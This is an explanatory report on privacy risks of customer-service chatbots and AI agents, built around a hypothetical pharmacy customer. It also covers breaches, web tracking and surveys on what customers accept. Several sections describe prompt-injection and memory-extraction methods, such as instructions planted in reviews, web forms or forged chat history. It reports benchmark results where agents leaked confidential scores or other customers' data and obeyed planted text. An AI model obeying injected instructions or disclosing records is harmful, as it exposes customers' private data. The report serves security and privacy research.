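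Agents can have a similar store, called a memory, that holds past requests and how the agent handled them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tests two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One helps clinicians search health records, and the other shops online. Each memory held 200 past requests, and the agent retrieved the three or four most similar ones as examples for each new task. The researchers asked for these examples in a form the agent could deliver, such as text typed into a search box. Plain requests for the retrieved text worked less well, partly because these agents write code or click on web pages instead of producing prose.

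Thirty such requests extracted 50 of the 200 past requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The agents disclosed almost all the records that reached their prompts, but the thirty attacks retrieved only 55 different records for the health agent and 27 for the shopping agent. Retrieval limited the totals because similar requests kept bringing up the same records.

The design of the memory made a large difference to how much the attacker could extract. The health agent originally compared requests by their spelling, and the attacker extracted 50 past requests. In one version that compared them by meaning, the attacker extracted 20. A bigger memory leaked a smaller share of its contents. When it held 500 requests, the original attack extracted 59.

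This attack works only if several people share the memory. If the pharmacy keeps a separate memory for each customer, Nadine's chats cannot appear in a stranger's prompt. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack that gets around this separation using an external tool the attacker controls. When a customer's request triggers the tool, the agent passes stored records to it, and the attacker's influence persists into later sessions. The attack recovered up to 80% of records when customers could trigger the tool without limit, and 47% when they triggered it 20 times. In systems where users sign in, the attacker could also link the records to their identities. The attack requires the pharmacy to connect its agent to the malicious tool, which could happen if it installed one from a careless or dishonest supplier.

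### Shared caches

Businesses that rent the same model may also share its prompt cache. The cache saves intermediate results from processing a prompt, so the model can skip that work when a later prompt begins with the same text. The answer then starts sooner, and the time difference can reveal that somebody recently sent the same text. Du and colleagues list side channels, through which a system leaks information indirectly, among the risks of software built around language models.

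Suppose each of the pharmacy's prompts begins with a fixed instruction, followed by the customer's name and probable condition. An attacker who rents the same model sends the instruction, Nadine's name and "type 2 diabetes", and times the reply. If the reply starts unusually fast, that suggests the pharmacy has sent those words. The attacker never sees the stored prompt and can only confirm a guess. Guessing is feasible for a condition from a list of twenty, but much harder for a question in Nadine's own words.

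The attack works only if the provider shares the cache between its business customers, the saved results have not expired, and the attacker knows the start of the pharmacy's prompt word for word. Repeating the test to average out network delays hardly helps, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache. A visitor to the pharmacy's chat window usually cannot attempt the attack, since the pharmacy's software places its own text before the visitor's. Giving each business a separate cache prevents this attack between businesses.

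### Agents that can look up customers

The language model inside an agent receives its operator's instructions and the data it has to process as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish them. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes an instruction into text the agent will read, such as a product review or a comment on a support ticket, and the model may follow it as if it came from the operator. If the pharmacy's agent can search all chats and reply to the comment's author, an attacker needs no other access to obtain customers' chats.

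*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving a clue in its final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both models now have successors.

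Even a 0.5% success rate is a problem if an attacker can post unlimited comments. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

Agents may also disclose customer data simply because somebody asks. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce, which sells customer-record software, tested this in *CRMArena-Pro*. They filled two Salesforce systems with invented data, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. For each system, they wrote 240 requests that an agent should refuse. A third were for another customer's private details, such as a phone number or an order, and the rest were about internal figures and confidential company rules.

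With standard instructions, the nine models refused at most 2.9% of the requests on the business-to-business system, and several refused none. When the researchers added an explicit rule to decline requests for sensitive information, refusals of single-message requests rose to 62.9% for GPT-4o mini and 24.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only to 1.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. The rule worked less well in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini refused 47.9%. It also made some models worse at legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on two customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

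A separate model checked only whether each agent had refused or recognised that the information was confidential. An agent that looked for a phone number and failed to find it would therefore also fail the test, so a refusal rate near zero does not mean that the agents disclosed the data in all other cases.

Models have become much better at customer relationship management (CRM) tasks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 83.6% of 555 tasks, while the best model in CRMArena-Pro completed about 58% of a different set. The newer benchmark does not measure confidentiality.

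*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how current models handle confidential data. Nineteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted each of 41 office tasks three times in simulated versions of Salesforce, Slack and other business software. The test software blocked and recorded every attempted change, and a person reviewed each run that the software flagged.

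In 249 of the 2,304 runs with an answer (11%), the main violation was sending, or trying to send, sensitive data to the wrong audience. Eighteen of the 19 models did this at least once. In one task, a customer asked how its account was doing. The records held the answer next to a confidential score for the risk that the customer would not renew, much like the "risk of leaving" line in Nadine's prompt. Twelve models told the customer the score at least once, and seven did so in all three runs.

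At least once, each of the 19 models also followed text that the researchers had planted in the records. A good result on one kind of work did not predict a good result on another. For example, GPT-6 Astra committed no violations in 15 runs on patients' support tickets, but committed at least one in 12 of 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents.

Most of the tasks contained a deliberate trap, so the 11% is not an estimate for everyday use. The instructions for most tasks also had no rule about who may see which data, so a company with stricter instructions might get better results. Neither of the newer benchmarks repeats CRMArena-Pro's confidential requests, so they cannot show how far refusal rates have risen since 2025. However, current models still disclose information they should not.

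Agents can reveal a customer's data even when nobody is trying to obtain it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, took 87 tasks from a simulated shop and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person asking for help. The shop's search tool returned only the first match. When that match was the wrong customer, 13 agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed the other customer's data in about 92%. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, still changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five, because the search result gave no sign of a second match.

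Returning both customers reduced wrong changes to about 5% of conversations, but the agents often read both profiles to tell the customers apart, and they revealed the other person's details in 30 to 39% of conversations. A tool that returned no account until the customer supplied a matching street avoided both problems, at least for honest customers. The researchers created these coincidences deliberately, but a retailer with millions of customers will have some real ones.

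### What each attack requires

The table compares the routes by what an attacker needs. The last column shows whether a company can block each route by never training a model on customer data.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Is a chat window enough? | Closed without training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting names from a fine-tuned model | Access to the model and the text around each name | Rarely | Yes |
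| Retraining a model to revive old data | The weights, or permission to retrain the model and read its probabilities | No | Yes |
| Membership inference on training data | The person's record and usually the model's probabilities | Rarely | Yes |
| Reconstructing text from embeddings | Stolen embeddings, plus the embedding model or leaked pairs | No | No |
| Reconstructing a recommender's prompt | The model's probabilities and many practice requests | No | No |
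| Detecting a customer among a prompt's examples | The customer's history and past recommendations | Yes | No |
| Drawing records from a shared store or memory | Ordinary requests | Yes | No |
| Drawing records from a separate memory | Control of a tool that the agent uses | No | No |
| Timing a shared cache | An account with the same provider and the start of the prompt | No | No |
| Manipulating or questioning an agent | A way to write to the agent, or to leave text it will read | Yes | No |

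OpenAI's default of not training on business customers' data therefore helps only with the first three rows, and only as long as the business does not itself fine-tune a model on that data. The leaks that require only a chat window happen because the shop's software lets one customer's request reach another customer's data. If a pharmacy never trains a model on its chats but keeps them all in one shared store, it prevents attacks that take a lot of preparation but remains exposed to one that any customer can try.

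## What measurements and breaches show about systems in use

Researchers can rarely inspect the servers of a company like Nadine Roth's pharmacy, but they can open its website in a browser they control, type invented details and record everything the browser sends. The destination of each request shows whether the data went to the website's owner (the first party) or to another company (a third party).

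### Text typed into websites

*Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) measured how often third-party scripts capture what visitors type, using 15,000 websites drawn from the million most popular. Its crawler visited 125,355 pages from California and filled in the forms without submitting them. On 38.52% of the sites, third-party scripts were set up to detect key presses. This is weak evidence that they collected the text, since a script may only need to react to keyboard shortcuts. On 3.18% of the sites, or about 480, a script also sent the typed text to a third party's server. The text included email addresses on 1.09% of the sites, phone numbers on 0.15% and passwords on 0.01%.

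Some of this traffic probably serves the visitor. Google's search-box script sent typed text on 0.60% of the sites, most likely to suggest searches. The method misses some collection, because it detects typed text only in plain form or common encodings, and only when the script listened for key presses. The 3.18% is therefore a minimum for typed text that reaches third parties, but it does not show how much of that collection visitors would object to or whether the collection breaks American wiretap law.

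Microsoft Clarity's session replay script ran on 10.32% of the sites and Hotjar's on 7.26%. A site's operator can mask text, so a script's presence alone does not show how much it records. Fullstory's script listened for key presses on 0.59% of the sites but sent typed text on only 0.10%.

### Chat windows on shop websites

Earlier research on chat windows mainly examined how they transmitted messages. *An Empirical Assessment of Security and Privacy Risks of Web-based Chatbots* (2022) found that 13,515 of the million most popular websites used at least one of five chat tools, and that 850 of those sites sent customers' messages without encryption. Small shops have since begun adding language models to their sites through plugins, ready-made add-ons that pass messages between the visitor and a rented model.

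In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of web pages from August 2024 for 17 such plugins and found them on 10,417 sites. By April 2025, the number had risen to 17,474. They visited 200 of the 10,417 sites and found a working chatbot on 125, so the totals overstate how many were in use.

In eight of the plugins, installed on about 8,000 of the sites, the visitor's browser sent back the earlier conversation with each new message, and the plugin did not check whether anyone had altered it. A visitor could therefore insert replies that the chatbot had never given. Seven of the eight also let the visitor add instructions that the model treated as the shop's own. In controlled tests, forged messages made models perform tasks outside their job, such as writing code, in 25 to 100% of cases, compared with 0 to 25% when the attacker sent only ordinary messages.

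A plugin that writes code for a stranger costs the shop money but doesn't expose customer data. The privacy risk comes from the tools that some plugins now connect to, such as order lookup. Strict instructions from the shop blocked many unwanted tasks but gave little protection against misuse of these tools. The maker of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half the affected sites, fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

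Fifteen plugins can also copy text from the shop's pages for the chatbot to use, without separating product descriptions from customer reviews. To find out how often reviews reached a chatbot, Kaya and colleagues picked 100 shops that used the most popular plugin and asked their chatbots about complaints already on the sites. Thirteen gave details from the reviews. In those shops, an attacker could try to plant a prompt injection by posting a review. The test did not check whether the 13 chatbots had access to customer records, so it shows an opening for attack but does not show that any customer data leaked. It also excluded more expensive products such as Zendesk and Intercom, which Kaya and colleagues consider less prone to these faults.

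### AI chatbots and browser assistants

General-purpose chatbots have trackers too. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, created a new account on each of 20 popular services and typed "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen services sent data to at least one third party. Three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent the question and parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity as readable text, together with the user's name and email address. Their privacy policies name some data recipients but not Clarity.

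More often, the leak came from the page's title and address. Some chatbots put words from the question into the page title, which support and advertising scripts collect by default. On Claude, the support tool Intercom received the user's name and email address as well as a title containing a word from the question. Fifteen of the 20 services sent third parties the conversation's address or identifying number. The recipient can use the number to link separate pieces of data to one conversation, although the number does not reveal what the user wrote. If anyone with the address can open the conversation, the recipient can read it too.

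*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of 25 chatbot services, found that 13 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers. More than 70% of tracker traffic went to four companies, including Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta. These companies can therefore follow activity on several competing chatbots.

Seven of the services that Jazlan and colleagues tested offer a private mode, and in that mode none of them sent a third party the user's identity or any part of the conversation. Each result comes from a single question, so it shows that a service can leak data but not how often. The researchers did not test chat windows embedded in other companies' websites, but a shop that runs session replay on a page with a chat window creates the conditions that exposed conversations on Genspark, because the replay script can read whatever the page displays.

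A customer's own software can also copy the shop's pages. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chrome extensions that use AI to summarise pages and answer questions about them. They opened ten public websites and ten behind a login with each extension, then asked it for a summary and then for a particular detail. Meanwhile, a program between the browser and the internet decrypted the traffic.

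Several assistants sent the contents of private pages to their makers' servers, including medical records from a university health portal. One, Merlin, also sent what users typed into forms, such as a Social Security number on a tax-refund page, and passed their questions to Google Analytics. Other designs exposed less. Perplexity's assistant sent the page's address to its server, which fetched the page itself and so could not read pages behind the user's login. Wiseone asked for permission on each new site. If Nadine used an assistant like Merlin at the pharmacy, the assistant's maker could receive her order details without a contract with the pharmacy.

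The evidence that these assistants build profiles is weaker. The researchers revealed five facts about an invented user, such as age and location, and then asked the assistants yes-or-no questions about them. After the facts appeared in searches, four assistants answered all five questions correctly. Visiting web pages that hinted at the same facts changed the answers to individual questions for only two of the ten assistants. Sider and Monica also answered yes to the questions about age and interests before the researchers revealed anything, so some of their correct answers were guesses.

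### What browser traffic leaves out

All these methods trace data only as far as the first server that receives it. If the pharmacy's server sends Nadine's chat to a model provider, her browser sends nothing to that provider, so an outside auditor has no request to record. The auditor also has no request to record when the pharmacy copies the chat into her customer profile or uses it to train a model.

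Companies can also send tracking data through their own addresses. Microsoft's Copilot sends Clarity's data to a Copilot address, and the data ChatGPT sends to its own site includes fields used by the analytics companies Datadog and Statsig. Jazlan and colleagues found no conversation text in Copilot's Clarity data. They counted both flows as first-party because the browser sent them to the services' own addresses. A low third-party count can therefore mean that a service shares little data, or that it shares data after receiving it.

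It can also mean that the service's owner has an advertising business of its own. Google's Gemini and Meta AI contacted no third parties in the test, but Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements, starting that December. Jazlan and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Copilot have also introduced advertising. A service can show advertisements without using the text of conversations to choose them, and an auditor who records only browser traffic cannot tell whether it does. Outsiders mostly depend on what the company declares.

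Browser traffic also cannot show whether a person reads a conversation. For example, the customer's browser sends no new request when a moderator opens a flagged chat.

### Four cases and their causes

Breaches and security flaws provide some of the missing evidence about servers. All four cases below involve software that companies use to talk to customers, but only one depends on how a language model works.

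| Case | Made public | Cause | Specific to language models? | Was data stolen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | August 2025 | Stolen access tokens | No | Yes |
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | Prompt injection through a web form | Yes | Researchers showed that it was possible |
| Sears Home Services | March 2026 | Databases without passwords | No | Unknown |
| Dialogflow CX | July 2026 | Chatbots shared one environment for running code | No | No known case |

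### Open storage at Sears Home Services

Sears Home Services, which repairs appliances in the United States, uses an AI assistant called Samantha to answer customers' chats and phone calls. In February 2026, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases of these conversations that anyone with a web browser could open, according to a WIRED report that appears in AI News' *Sears Exposed AI Chatbot Phone Calls and Text Chats to Anyone* (2026).

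*Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs* (Fowler, 2026) describes English and Spanish records from 2024 to 2026 that contained names, home addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, and details of repairs and appointments. Fowler examined only a limited sample, and every file in it referred to Sears Home Services. Some transcripts linked to their source recordings, so a person who found one database could find the others.

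Reports differ on how much Sears chatbot data was exposed. Creative Collaboration's *Sears AI chatbot chats and audio files found exposed online* (2026) lists 3.7 million chat logs and 1.4 million audio files, which appears to make 5.1 million records.

| Type of record | Files |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of chats about scheduling | 2,116,011 |
| Scheduling logs, as spreadsheets and audio | 207,381 |
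| Recordings of phone calls, with their transcripts | 1,442,577 |
| Total | 3,765,969 |

The 1.4 million call files are therefore part of the 3.7 million. Fowler says the call files include transcripts as well as recordings, so there may have been fewer than 1.4 million calls.

Fowler heard numerous calls in which the customer had finished but not hung up, and the assistant kept recording, in some cases for up to four hours. These recordings captured conversations unrelated to a repair. A human agent would normally have ended such a call. The recordings may also include anyone else in the room, even if they never contacted Sears.

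Fowler notified the parent company, Transformco, and somebody closed the databases the next day. The company replied that it had forwarded the message to the person who managed Samantha, but Fowler heard nothing more. It remains unknown whether Sears or a contractor ran the databases, how long they had been open, and whether anyone else copied them.

In a second account, *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler attributes the exposure to a basic security failure rather than a sophisticated attack. A password would have kept strangers out, whatever model Samantha used. But the assistant left more for them to find because it produced a written record of each conversation. Deleting those records sooner would have reduced the damage.

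### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held access tokens that let programs read data in its customers' other software without a password. Intruders entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

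Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), places the main theft between 8 and 18 August. The thieves used the tokens to copy customer accounts, support cases and other records from companies' Salesforce systems. They then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

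Cloudflare (2025), an internet-services company, published an account of its own losses. It used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, but the stolen token also gave access to its support cases. On 17 August, the thieves copied the text of those cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. The text included contact details and whatever customers had written to the support team. Cloudflare searched it and found 104 of its own access tokens. A Cloudflare customer could lose data this way without ever opening the Drift chat window.

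The affected people learned of the theft slowly. Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, mentioned a security issue and asked companies to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but did not mention stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August and notified its own customers on 2 September, 16 days after the thieves copied their data. By then, Larsen and colleagues had added that the thieves also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

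Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and none of the accounts describes an attack on Drift's language model. The thieves could read so much data because companies had given the chatbot's connection access to it.

### Flaws in two chatbot platforms

Businesses use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer-service chatbots. The security company Varonis reported in *Rogue Agent* (2026) that a person with permission to edit one chatbot could take over others belonging to the same business. Developers can add Python code to a chatbot, and Google ran this code in an environment shared by all chatbots in the same project. Code added to one chatbot could overwrite the file that ran the added code for all of them. From then on, the attacker's version could copy each conversation and make any of the chatbots ask customers for their passwords.

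The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers could have exploited only if they had editing rights, for instance from a stolen employee account, and only in chatbots that used added code. A similar flaw could occur in any service that runs several programs without separating them properly.

Varonis reported the problem in November 2025, and Google fully fixed it in June 2026. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company had "no known indication of customer compromise", and Varonis knows of no attack either. But Varonis also says that Google's logs did not record the overwritten file and that an attacker could restore the chatbot's visible settings afterwards, so a careful attacker might have left few traces.

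The ForcedLeak vulnerability affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Many companies have a web form that puts a visitor's details straight into their Salesforce customer database. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes how the security company Noma placed instructions in such a form. When an agent later read the entry, it could follow the instructions and send customer records to an outside web address. An attacker needed only a public form, not an account or a stolen password.

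Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September, Salesforce had restricted the web addresses to which agents could send data and had regained control of an expired domain that attackers could have used. These changes block one route for sending data out, but they do not make the model better at recognising instructions hidden in a form, so the same attack could work again if another route were available.

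More such flaws have appeared since. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes prompt injection flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. It classifies them as actual harm because somebody exploited them to extract data. That person could have been a researcher demonstrating the flaws, so the entry is not firm evidence that criminals have stolen customer data this way.

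### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Three of the four cases have ordinary causes, but that proportion may not be typical of chatbot leaks. These cases became public because somebody found them, and some faults are much easier to find than others. A researcher can discover an open database from outside and recognise its contents at once, while a successful prompt injection may look like a normal conversation. Most of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined did not show shop owners the retrieved text that could contain an attacker's instructions, so a shop could miss such an attack.

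Publicity can also exaggerate the risk. Security companies sell protection against the flaws they announce, and a new kind of attack on AI attracts more attention than another system left without a password. Reports of severe flaws in chatbot platforms may therefore be common even if criminals seldom exploit those flaws.

Either Drift or Sears could be the larger case, depending on whether one counts incidents, companies or records. Drift was a single theft with hundreds of possible victims. The Sears case involved millions of files at one company, with no confirmed thief. To calculate a rate, a researcher would also need to know how many customer-service chatbots are in use and how many of them leaked nothing. These four cases were not chosen in advance and checked in the same way, as the 15,000 websites were in the study by Munir and colleagues, which could therefore report that 3.18% of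 the sites passed on typed text.

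## What surveys and user studies say customers accept

Customers rarely see what a model has inferred about them, so researchers have to show them the inferences before asking whether they mind. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues did this with 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026).

### Showing people their own inferences

The participants were nine men and nine women aged 18 to 54, and 15 of them used a language model every day. Each uploaded their ChatGPT history to the researchers' software, which analysed messages from up to 100 recent conversations. One OpenAI model listed facts from the messages, and a stronger one drew conclusions from those facts. For example, it might infer a salary of $180,000 to $250,000 from a job as a software engineer at Google. The software produced an average of 411 inferences per person, each linked to the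 messages it was based on.

Participants browsed the inferences for about 15 minutes and picked one from each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. For each category, the software then added the remaining inference it scored as most sensitive. One person had only one inference about relationships, so the group rated 215 in total. They used a five-point scale to say how much they agreed with statements such as "This inference feels like a violation of my personal boundaries" and "I did not expect the system to make this inference about me."

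Participants rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and reported much more interest than distress. One compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and their discomfort depended heavily on how surprised they were.

| Participants' rating of the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores for both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
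| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One woman learned that the model had inferred she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute this or regret anything she had typed, but she had not realised that her conversations could reveal it.

Of the 166 inferences that participants judged accurate, they saw little value in the system knowing 23, and 15 made them uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity. Another 22 inferences were inaccurate and also made participants uncomfortable. In one case, the model attributed a detail from a job advertisement to the participant who had pasted it in. The pharmacy's model made a similar mistake when it treated Nadine Roth's errand for her father as evidence that she had diabetes.

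Comfort also varied with who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI platform improving future conversations, 2.58 for advertisers choosing ads, and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the person's behalf. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the others. However, each question combined a recipient with a use, so we can't tell from the scores whether people objected to the recipient or the use. The distinction matters for the pharmacy because it both answers Nadine's questions and advertises to her.

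The controls people wanted depended on the problem. They wanted to correct or delete wrong inferences, and to keep some accurate ones but restrict who could use them. They also wanted inferences from a temporary task to expire, and some wanted to approve any transfer to another company. Seeing the original messages helped them decide. Monteiro and colleagues therefore propose controls for when a system forms an inference, while the inference is stored, and before it is passed on. They acknowledge that approving every use could become a burden.

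The study is better evidence of why people object than of how many would. Its participants were willing to upload their chat histories, and nobody used the inferences to sell them anything. The software also deliberately chose sensitive inferences for about half the ratings, so the percentages do not describe an ordinary profile.

### What larger surveys ask

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) will make your personal information" more secure, less secure or not much different. Seventy-one percent answered "less secure" and 3% "more secure", with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample. Meanwhile, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%, although Pew changed the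 wording of that question.

In the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of the 2,502 respondents who did not use chatbots said concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason, and 60% said lack of interest was a major reason.

Data privacy was also the most common concern about the future of generative AI in a commercial survey of American consumers by 451 Research, a market-research business owned by the financial-information company S&P Global. S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026) reports that 51.3% chose "risks to my data privacy" from more than a dozen options. The article describes the sample as representative of the population, but its text doesn't give the number of respondents or the full question.

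Both surveys asked about AI in general, and someone can expect AI to make their data less secure but still want to ask a pharmacy's chatbot a question. Surveys about shops are more specific, but many come from companies with a commercial interest. *UK shoppers back personalisation but resist AI data* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 UK consumers by Braze, which sells marketing software. In that survey, 70% wanted companies to understand their shopping preferences, but 43% would not share real-time browsing data or AI chat history, even for more personalised offers.

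The wording of a survey question can change how accepting customers appear. In a survey covered by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), 55.8% of online shoppers were very or somewhat comfortable with how retailers use AI. But in Talker Research's *Surveillance pricing*, 62% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about online retailers using personal data "to set different prices for different shoppers". Both can be true because people can like product recommendations and dislike personalized prices, so the first figure is not evidence that customers accept personalized pricing.

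### Why people share data they say they want to protect

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice. Researchers call this gap between stated concern and behaviour the privacy paradox.

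Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, reviews experiments that grouped people by how concerned they said they were about privacy, then had them use a simulated online shop. One shop asked participants when they took photographs, and how photogenic and conceited they were. Participants with high concern disclosed as much as those with low concern.

People may value privacy less than they tell pollsters, since saying that it matters requires no sacrifice. Cofone describes an experiment with two otherwise identical stores, one of which asked for more sensitive information. Customers tended to buy from whichever was cheaper. When prices were equal, they showed no preference, even though they could have protected their information at no extra cost.

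The other reading is that people cannot see how companies use their data, or cannot avoid it. Australia's privacy regulator, OAIC (2026), surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,504 people in March 2026. In RIMPA's summary of the results, *Australians Want Greater Transparency and Control Over Their Data* (2026), 78% said they had very little or no real control over how their data was collected and used. According to OIC Queensland (2026), 69% always or often accepted privacy policies without reading most or all of them, and this group was more likely to feel that consent was rarely or never a real choice. They may skip the policies because reading them would change nothing, but the survey cannot establish that.

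Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, tested whether uncertainty explains the gap better than temptation. After a short survey, 357 people chose between two Starbucks vouchers. One was worth $7, but Cofone would publish the person's name and favourite drink on a website. The other was worth $5, and nothing would be published. Participants could also wait a week for more details about the website before choosing. All the vouchers arrived at the same time, no matter when people decided.

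Someone worried about giving in to temptation should be willing to pay to commit to the private voucher early, while someone unsure of the risk should be willing to pay to wait for information. Cofone therefore charged one group $1 for waiting and another group $1 for deciding immediately, deducted from their vouchers.

| Group | Private voucher now | Published voucher now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
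| No penalty (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 (118 people) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now cost $1 (120 people) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that people mainly respond to uncertainty, because many waited when deciding immediately became more expensive. But the extra dollar they got for waiting was reason enough to wait. The people who gave up a dollar are more informative. About 14% paid to wait and 10% paid to commit to privacy, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. Another 29% gave up a dollar to choose the published voucher immediately, perhaps because they did not want to deal with a second email.

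The results also suggest that some people value privacy. In the group with no penalty, 30 of the 93 people who chose immediately gave up $2 to keep a harmless detail off a website. People can also disclose less in practice than they say they would. *Unpacking the intention-behavior gap in privacy decision making* describes an experiment with internet-connected devices in which people using a real settings screen disclosed less than people who were only asked what they would do.

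Each reading is probably right for some people and some choices, but neither makes Nadine's chat message good evidence that she accepts the diabetes label. Cofone's participants knew what they would disclose and how much they would get for it. Nadine wanted to know whether a syrup was safe, and nobody offered her an answer without the profiling.

### Contextual integrity at the pharmacy

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as "contextual integrity", meaning that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which a person gave it. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness would still object if the doctor told the patient's employer.

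Tran and colleagues list five features of a flow: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing any one feature can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. The table applies these features to Nadine.

| Flow | What differs from asking a pharmacist | Does it fit the norms of a pharmacy? |
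|---|---|---|
| The chatbot uses her question to answer it | Very little | Yes |
| The shop uses her question to choose a discount | She gave the information for safety, and the shop uses it to sell | Doubtful |
| A session replay vendor receives the chat | The recipient is a company she may not know about | Only if the vendor keeps it confidential and works solely for the shop |
| The shop records that her father needs test strips | The information concerns someone who never contacted the shop | For the delivery, but probably not for a profile |

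The diabetes label is harder to classify because nobody sent it. The shop created it by combining information that Nadine gave for other reasons. One solution is to treat the label as new information and ask whether a pharmacist who guessed a customer's illness could pass the guess to the sales department. Most people would probably say no. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study objected on similar grounds when a system turned text they had entered for one task into a lasting claim about them.

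The framework is less decisive when people disagree about the setting. Nadine's pharmacy also sells groceries, and supermarket customers are used to discounts based on past purchases. Norms can also change as people get used to a practice, so a company might make profiling seem normal just by continuing it. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether a new flow serves the purposes of the setting. A pharmacy exists partly to help people take medicines safely, and customers who fear being profiled may stop asking about drug interactions.

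Tran and colleagues asked 300 ChatGPT users to each rate 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared the user's conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100 for how appropriate the sharing was. Failing to inform people lowered the average rating by about 4 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2 points. Neither the recipient, such as a hospital or an insurer, nor the purpose, such as research or advertising, had a detectable effect.

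People may distinguish mainly between the company they are talking to and everyone else, which could explain why this result seems to contradict both Nissenbaum's theory and the preference for the platform that Monteiro and colleagues found. The scenarios described sharing with outside organisations, while the large difference in Monteiro and colleagues' smaller study was between the platform and outsiders. Participants in that study also gave advertisers and outside tools similar scores. The safeguards did not make sharing popular. Even with consent requested, conversations anonymised and identifying details removed, the estimated rating for sharing with an American hospital was only 41.

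### What opinion data can contribute to a legal judgement

When a company relies on legitimate interest under the GDPR, the balancing test considers what people reasonably expect, and surveys can provide partial evidence of that. If the pharmacy argues that customers expect their chat questions to affect their discounts, a survey showing that few of them know about it would weaken the argument. User studies can also identify the details that make a use of data surprising, which helps a company decide what to explain. The law firm Pinsent Masons uses the Australian survey this way, comparing public expectations with companies' legal duties.

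A survey cannot settle what is reasonable, because people can expect a practice and still object to it. Monteiro and colleagues' participants found 12 inferences intrusive but not surprising. If expecting a practice were enough to justify it, companies could weaken customers' protection by making intrusive practices common. A majority's comfort with a practice also cannot replace the consent of a customer who objects. In Pew's survey, 71% expect AI to make their data less secure, but that does not make any particular system unlawful.

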